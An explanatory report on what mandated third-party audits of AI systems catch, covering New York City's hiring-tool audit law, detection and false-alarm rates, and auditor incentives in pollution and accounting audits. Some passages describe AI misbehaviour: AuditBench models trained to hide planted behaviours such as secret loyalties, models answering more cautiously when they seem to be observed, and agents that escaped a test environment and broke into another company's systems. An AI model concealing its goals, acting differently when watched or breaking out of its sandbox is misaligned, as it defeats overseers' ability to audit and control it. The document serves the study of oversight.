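# What Mandated Third-Party Audits of AI Systems Catch in Practice

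## What a third-party audit is and how to measure what it catches

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body that neither built nor uses the system checks it, or the company responsible for it, against stated criteria. Laws have only recently begun to require such audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools. It is one of the first laws to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithms, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Courts and regulators sometimes order a single company to accept an outside monitor. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

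It is fairly easy to establish whether an audit took place but much harder to find out whether it caught the system's defects, and the public usually has no way to tell.

### Terms and parties

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it may be part of an audit. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for the formal process an organisation carries out and "evaluation" for the test it runs on the model during that process. In banking, validation is a check, by people independent of a model's developers, that the model is sound and fit for its use. Those people often work for the bank, so validation is not always a third-party audit. It is still worth studying alongside audits because a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid and can compare that with what the model predicted.

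Monitoring means continued observation after an audit, to catch changes that make the audit's conclusions out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep altering their systems. A court-ordered monitor, by contrast, is a person or firm that checks, often over several years, whether a company is obeying an order.

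"Audit" and related terms have no standard definitions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for checks of the technology alone and "assurance" for checks of both the technology and the company's processes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" as a general term for all such checks. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more strictly, as requiring deep access to non-public information, and wrote that by this definition it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. A statement that outsiders have audited a model may therefore mean that they queried it through a public interface or that they inspected internal records.

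Four parties have a stake in an audit's result. The audited company knows the system best and usually pays. The auditor sees what the company or the law allows. The regulator sets or enforces the criteria, and the public relies on the outcome but sees the least of it. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, the developer hires the auditor, receives the full report and publishes a redacted copy.

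These are the main regimes:

| Regime | Who must undergo the check | Against what | By whom | Legal or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | An independent auditor | Legal duty |
| US bank model guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Soundness and fitness for use | People independent of the model's developers | Supervisory guidance |
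| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | The act's obligations | An independent auditing organisation | Legal duty |
| Court and regulator orders | The company named in the order | The terms of the order | An outside monitor or assessor | Legal duty for that company |
| Illinois frontier law | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The act's safety and disclosure requirements | An independent third party | Legal duty from January 2028 |
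| Frontier reviews to date | Developers that agree to take part | Terms agreed with the reviewer | Outside evaluators | Voluntary |

The bank row needs a qualification. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 letter. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the agencies say the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

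All the evidence on frontier models so far comes from voluntary arrangements. As far as public records show, no frontier developer had completed a legally mandated audit by December 2026. Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Latham & Watkins (2026) found no similar requirement in California's or New York's law. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but these voluntary pledges set no date for finishing the audits, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

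Outside evaluators have produced a small body of work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A second exercise ran from August to October, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies can decline to take part, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The developers reviewed are therefore not a random sample, and nobody knows what a reviewer would have found at those that stayed out.

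### Why the number of findings is a poor measure

An audit's detection rate is the share of the defects present that it finds. Nobody can compute it from the audit report alone, because the report doesn't include the defects the auditor missed. Suppose that auditor A reports ten defects in a system that has twelve, and auditor B reports ten in a system that has a hundred. Both reports list ten defects, but A has found 83% of the defects and B has found 10%. A report with no findings is even less informative, since it could mean that the system is sound or that the auditor was careless.

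More findings do not necessarily mean a better audit either, since an auditor who flags every system will catch every defective one. The second number to ask for is therefore the false-alarm rate, the share of sound systems that an audit wrongly flags. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI reviewers that look for faults in code, results and data, found that the two rates move together, because a reviewer can reach any detection rate by blocking more work. It concludes that a detection rate reported without its false-alarm rate and the rules the reviewer worked under does not apply to other settings.

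Both rates also assume agreement on what counts as a defect, and for AI systems there is little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's known problems, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that no standard exists for a rigorous one. In practice, the law or contract defines what counts as a defect, and the detection rate for anything outside that definition is near zero, however diligent the auditor is. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed regime could miss the most consequential risks altogether, and gives the example of the New York City law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

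### Finding out what an audit missed

The cleanest way to know how many defects were present is to plant them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained each model to be less likely to disclose its behaviour when questioned. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per run. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the target to continue.

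Results varied widely around those averages. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against disclosure. Results also varied by type of defect. Adding transcript summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool, lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but the agent then identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It identified a hidden concern with animal welfare less often with the summaries, in 37 runs compared with 60 using chat alone. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of auditor, method and kind of defect.

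The set-up also made the auditor's task easier in some respects. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent's instructions told it to look for one, and allowing ten guesses made lucky hits more likely. Because there were no sound models and the agent always had to name something, the experiment gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would presumably find more.

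It is unclear how well such figures transfer to live systems. Real defects may be subtler than planted ones, and the system may behave differently when it is examined. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work at an AI lab.

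A second audit of the same system needs no planted flaws. Say that one auditor finds 12 defects, another working separately finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first auditor caught 6 of the 10 that the second one found, which suggests a detection rate of about 60%. If 12 defects are 60% of the total, the total is about 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, and the general formula is

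N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. Between them the two auditors have found 16 defects, so around four remain. The estimate holds only if finding a defect in one audit makes it neither more nor less likely that the other audit finds it. Auditors with similar training tend to miss the same difficult defects, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

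A second check can also address the reasoning in a report. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR, which had seen some non-public material, judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, so this kind of finding does not establish how large the risk is.

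Later outcomes provide further evidence if someone records them. A bank can compare its predicted defaults with the actual ones. An employer has less evidence, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. For rare catastrophic harms, many years can pass without an event whether the audit was good or useless.

A serious incident after a clean report also shows that the audit missed something or did not look for it, but a single case does not show how often this happens. How much people can learn from an incident depends on the investigation that follows. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues.

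### What a clean report is worth

With estimates of the two rates, it is possible to calculate how much reassurance a clean report, one that finds no serious defect, should provide. Let p be the share of systems that have a serious defect before the audit, s the detection rate (here, the chance that the audit flags a defective system) and f the false-alarm rate. The chance that a system is defective despite its clean report is

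p(1−s) / [p(1−s) + (1−p)(1−f)]

The numerator is the share of all systems that are defective and still receive a clean report. The denominator is the share of all systems, defective or sound, that receive a clean report.

Among 1,000 systems with p = 20% and f = 5%, 200 are defective and 800 are sound, and 760 of the sound ones receive clean reports. If s = 50%, the audit also passes 100 defective systems, so 100 of the 860 clean reports, or about 12%, are wrong. If s = 90%, it passes only 20 defective systems, and about 3% of clean reports are wrong. A clean report from the weaker audit is still useful because it lowers the chance that a system is defective from 20% to about 12%, but most readers would probably take "no serious defect found" to mean a lower risk than that.

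When s equals f, the formula returns p, so the report provides no information about the defect. This is true of any defect that the criteria leave out, and it can be almost true of a careful audit. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a language model does better on the published form of test questions than on other forms of the same questions. In simulated audits of 200 mathematics questions with a planted ten-point advantage, the method's strict rule for declaring an advantage caught it 5% of the time. The rule's false-alarm rate was at most 0.4%. If 20% of models had such an advantage, a clean result under that rule would lower the chance only to about 19%. A less strict reading of the same data caught the planted advantage 96% of the time. With that reading, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1%, even assuming a false-alarm rate of 5%.

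The hardest number to obtain is p. If companies with bad systems avoid audits or keep the reports private, an estimate of p from the published reports will be too low for systems in general.

### Repairs made before the auditor arrives

An audit can also work by deterrence. A company that expects one may find and repair defects beforehand, in which case the auditor finds nothing because the requirement has already led the company to fix them. Suppose 40 of 100 systems are defective and the audit catches half of those, so it catches 20 and leaves 20 in use. If companies repair 20 of the defective systems in advance because they expect the audit, the same auditor catches 10 and leaves 10 in use. The early repairs halve both the number of findings and the number of defective systems still in use.

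This deterrent effect should depend on the detection rate and the consequences of being caught. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If a company thinks an audit has an even chance of exposing a violation, the expected fine is at most $500,000, which is small for a developer with revenue above $500 million. Most of the deterrence would then have to come from other consequences, such as bad publicity or lost customers.

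There is little evidence of deterrence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expecting independent review may lead developers to invest earlier in stronger safeguards. They also cite tests by British and American government institutes, but those are examples of detection, since the testers found problems that developers then fixed before release.

Early repairs do not appear in audit reports, and companies rarely publish a record of them. Findings would also drop if companies hid their defects better or withdrew their worst systems from the scope of the audit. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know the condition of the systems before the requirement was announced and to follow similar companies that did not face an audit, ideally with audits assigned at random.

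## Deciding which systems are audited

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer decides whether a system needs an audit, and outsiders have almost no way to check that decision.

### How the law defines a covered tool

The city council passed the law in late 2021. Its definition covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation (quoted in full by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals). The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Auditing Work* that they knew of no product that fully replaces people in hiring, so in practice coverage depends on the meaning of "substantially assist".

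The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined those words in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement. The tool does not have to make the final choice; in one of the rule's examples, software that screens résumés at an early stage needs an audit.

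The department published two drafts before the final rule, and the second narrowed the test. The first draft, published in September 2022, also covered outputs that "modify" a conclusion. The *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), published that December, dropped that word. If a recruiter ranks an applicant tenth, then moves her up to fifth after seeing the tool's score, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion. But an employer could argue that the score has not overruled that conclusion.

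One later change instead widened the law's coverage. The December draft covered a tool only if its developers had refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the final rule removed that condition. The rule still covers a tool only if a computer chooses at least some of the inputs and their weights. As Groves and colleagues point out, a formula whose weights a person set by hand therefore falls outside the law, even if that person meant to discriminate.

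The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) objected that the first draft of the rule would cover fewer tools than the statute, because "substantial" ordinarily means considerable or important. The law firm Proskauer Rose (2022) also read the draft as narrowing the statute's wording. The Center described several ways an employer could avoid the draft's test, such as giving several tools equal weight, so that none would count, or giving a tool the same weight as an interview.

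The Center also noted that a tool with 40% of the weight might escape the audit requirement while one with 15% did not. Suppose one employer bases its decisions 40% on a tool's score, 40% on an interview and 20% on references. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule its other conclusions. A second employer gives the same score 15% of the weight and gives 17 other factors 5% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other factors.

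Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023, and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners later that year. Hiring-tool vendors had pressed for narrower definitions and exceptions. Civil society groups, which included some of the paper's authors, often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it.

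The paper attributes the narrow scope to industry lobbying and describes the "substantially assist" wording as a last-minute addition, but those words were already in the 2021 statute, and the department's three-part test was in the first draft. The January comments therefore can't be the source of the test, though they may help explain why it survived. The better evidence of earlier lobbying comes from interviewees familiar with the law's drafting, who said that vendors and large employers had worked to weaken the definition.

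### The employers' case for a narrow definition

Employers thought even the narrowed definition was too broad. SHRM, which had more than 5,500 members in the city, told the department that the definition could still cover software that only sorts applicants by when and where they can work (SHRM, 2023). It asked for explicit exemptions for scheduling tools, skills screening, and personality and leadership assessments. It also said that employers had to guess which of their systems the law covered, and that barring them from doing the audits themselves would raise their costs.

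Covered employers also face a delay, because they must give notice at least ten business days before using a tool. In a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the hospital system NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 per post. It said it could not process them effectively without data analytics and that the waiting period would prolong staff shortages.

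Another commenter on the same page argued that the usual alternative, human screening, is worse. A person skims a CV for ten seconds, sees the applicant's name and school, and records no reason for the decision, so nobody can audit it. If the cost of an audit leads employers back to that method, the law could increase discrimination. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that, according to a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, some clients had given up their tools and others worried about losing a way to reach more diverse candidates. Neither the article nor the comment gives figures for bias in the human screening that replaces the tools.

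SHRM's argument is most persuasive for software that matches applicants to shifts. It is weaker for skills and personality tests, because their scores may differ between groups and the audit is meant to measure those differences. SHRM also complains about uncertainty, which a broader definition could address. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. That would include more tools than SHRM wants, but employers would know which tools were covered, and the city could still exempt scheduling software by name. Outsiders could also check whether a tool is covered far more easily than they could check how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, much as anyone can look up whether a listed company passes the revenue threshold in Illinois's frontier law.

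### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might. They also checked the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They were told to save anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then discarded the false positives. A follow-up email to the employers turned up two audit reports the students had missed.

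Among 391 employers, the study found 18 that had posted audit reports, 13 that had posted the notices the law requires for applicants, and 11 that had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

The sample probably makes publication look more common than it was. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, which included employers they had added from a pilot search for published audits. The pilot had found 14 employers with reports. If all 14 were on the list, we would expect about 11 in the sample, more than half of the 18. Most of the other employers were on the list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little information about lower-paid work. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

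Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have chosen not to publish its audit, may send its notices by email or post, or may have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, but a visitor to the employer's website cannot tell them apart, so the study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

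It is not known how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The 18 reports would mean that 90% had published if it covered 20 employers, but only 9% if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but nobody checked whether they were right. One employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered, so even a published audit does not prove that the law required one.

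Some employers may also have misread the test. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told Columbia News Service that companies escape the law by claiming some human involvement. Wright and colleagues found employers stating on websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. Such employers are not exempt if a tool's score outweighs every other factor, because the law covers that use too.

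A longer search found more audits but met the same difficulty. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for reports from July 2023 to November 2024 and collected 44, which covered 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, and compared this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. This suggests that many tools have no public audit, but the size of the gap is unclear because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

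### What the state found when it checked the city

A regulator could settle many of these cases by asking employers which tools they use and how. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

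The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. In September 2024 a department spokesperson had told Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints about the law. The lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance, because so many test calls never reached the department and because applicants could complain about a tool only if they knew it had screened them.

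The state Comptroller's staff then repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. They found at least 17 potential problems, where the department had found one. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

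If all 17 problems were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. This is at best a rough detection rate for the regulator's review of published reports, because some of the 17 may be false alarms and the state's staff may have missed other problems. It does not measure how often the auditors missed bias in the hiring tools. The two reviews have at most one problem in common, which is too little overlap to estimate the total number of problems as one would from two independent audits.

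The review also could not detect the most basic violation, which is failing to publish a required audit. According to Timko and Schmidt, the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. An employer that ignored the law or wrongly decided it was exempt would not have been on those lists.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better, review published audits more closely, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had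 complained about. It also declined to investigate fully the 17 potential violations the state had found, so it may never become clear how many were real.

Sources disagree about how far the city could have gone in looking for violations. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

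DLA Piper advised employers in January 2026 to prepare for more frequent investigations and for penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a sign of where regulation was heading. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

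### How accurate audits can give a false picture

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with a poor result may keep using its tool as long as it publishes the figures. But an impact ratio below 0.8 is treated as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, and a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use the published figure in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying with the city's law at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a bad result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool, claiming an exemption or keeping the report private.

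These choices produce a selection effect that can make the published audits misleading even if each one is accurate. In a hypothetical case, 100 employers each use one hiring tool, and 40 of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one group. Half the employers claim an exemption, and the rest obtain accurate audits. Four of the audited employers then drop their tools because of poor results, and 12 others keep using theirs but withhold the reports.

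| Stage | Tools with a low ratio | Other tools | Share with a low ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Half claim an exemption | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Four drop a tool with a low ratio | 16 | 30 | 35% |
| Twelve withhold a poor result | 4 | 30 | 12% |

The public sees 34 reports, and 12% of them show a low ratio. Among the 96 tools still in use, about 38% have a low ratio. Checking the 34 reports more carefully would not reveal this difference, because they are accurate.

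In this example the exemptions reduce the number of audits without changing the share of bad results, because employers with good and bad tools claim them equally often. In practice an employer that suspects a problem has more reason to claim an exemption, which would widen the gap. Dropping a tool differs from the other two choices because it takes the tool out of use. The law may then have worked as intended, depending on what replaces the tool. METR's pilot with frontier developers could be distorted in the same way, since companies could leave it without the public knowing.

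There are signs that this is happening in New York. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of that rule. The two findings are not directly comparable, because one audit produces many ratios and a tool falls short if any one of them is too low. Auditors who sell help addressing bias may also have a commercial reason to think it is common.

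Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in the city. These cases show that some results are missing from the public record, but they are too few to correct the published figures.

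Both research teams recommend that employers file their audits in a central repository. That would make it harder to remove a report or overwrite it with a newer one, which Gerchick and colleagues saw repeatedly. A repository would not expose employers that file nothing because they claim to be exempt. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested requiring vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. Vendors know who their customers are, so the city could also require them to list those without an audit, although it has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

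## Appointing and paying the auditor

An employer or developer that accepts it needs an audit usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. This gives an auditor that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Lawmakers can change who picks, pays and can dismiss the auditor, whether the auditor may sell the client other services, and who checks its work.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
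|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, experimental system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeat a sample of readings |
| Accounts of US listed companies | The company | The company | A national oversight board, which inspects a selection |
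| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's vendor | The employer or the vendor | The city, mainly after complaints |
| METR's frontier assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR's donors | No official inspector |

The power to dismiss usually belongs to whoever picks the auditor, since a client can simply decline to rehire it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

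The best evidence on these choices comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends its readings to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required its staff to have relevant degrees, and let the regulator strike off an auditor that filed false readings. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. The researchers concluded that auditors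 were often not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fund based pay on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

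Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

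These results also give a rough upper bound on the share of violations that auditors caught. Under the old system, the colleges found that 44.3% of readings broke the limit, while auditors reported violations in about 15.5%, so auditors caught at most 35% of violations. Under the new system, the figures were about 38.5% and 33.1%, so they caught at most 86%. The true rates are lower if some reported violations were false alarms.

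Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

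Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because an honest audit report was likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a plant's electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Local Law 144 sets no penalty for a poor impact ratio, so a similar reform in New York might improve the accuracy of audits more than it improves the hiring tools.

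### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system had randomly assigned auditors, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can go on inventing readings. If the colleges repeat some readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment without a regulated fee might leave the auditor with too little money to take the measurements.

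The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had checked one of their readings there.

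A government that adopted only central payment therefore could not count on an 80% fall in false reports. The full package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

AI audits differ from this case in how much a second auditor can repeat. An analyst could recalculate the impact ratios in a hiring audit from the same applicant data with fairly little work. A frontier developer's safety case depends on many judgements, so two competent, honest teams might disagree about it.

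### What inspectors find in audits of company accounts

In the United States, listed companies still pay their own auditors, but the government has added inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits and found serious deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). A serious deficiency means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the 2024 rate at 39% and the 2023 rate at 46%.

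The rates differ greatly by type of firm:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The "Big Four" US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| The six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

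PCAOB inspectors select most audits for inspection because the audits look risky, and select some at random, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The deficiency rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for all audits. They could also change from one year to the next because inspectors changed how they select audits.

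A deficiency rate also doesn't measure how many errors auditors missed. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That total matches the number of audits inspected at the six largest firms, and Ho and Flook's figures imply that about 39 of those were deficient. So at most one of the 39 is known to have missed an error that required a restatement. But a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error, so the others may have missed errors that nobody has found yet.

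The Big Four's improvement is also in dispute. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at one in 14,000. Before the reports came out, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one member of its board and cut its budget. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report. The final Big Four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date, which would fit late changes to some findings. The article calls this speculation, because the process is confidential. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

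Some of the improvement is probably real, since the Big Four's rate was already falling before the board changed. Rates also fell at smaller US firms, which makes special treatment for the Big Four a less likely explanation but could also mean that inspections became more lenient generally. By contrast, regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at members of the six largest networks in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The figures are not directly comparable, because each country's regulator runs its own inspections.

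Any official body that inspects AI auditors would face the same problem. If its board or budget depends on people who favour the industry, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a fall in the number of deficiencies meant better audits or weaker inspections.

### Tenure, fees and other services

Some reformers want companies to change auditors regularly, before the two become too close. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, but Congress did not require it in the Act. The drawback is that each new auditor must learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a lot of effort, a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year.

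Rotation may not be enough. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but false reporting was still widespread, perhaps because the plant chose the next auditor and could look for another lenient one.

Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Credit ratings are opinions about the future, as are parts of a frontier audit, so they may be closer to AI auditing than pollution readings are. However, the study compared existing ratings, so the companies that gave an agency more business may also have differed in other ways.

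A very low fee can be as worrying as a generous one. The auditors in Gujarat sold audits for less than the measurements cost, which a regulator could have spotted by comparing the two amounts. Similarly, anyone who knew the fee for an AI audit could estimate how many days of expert work it would buy.

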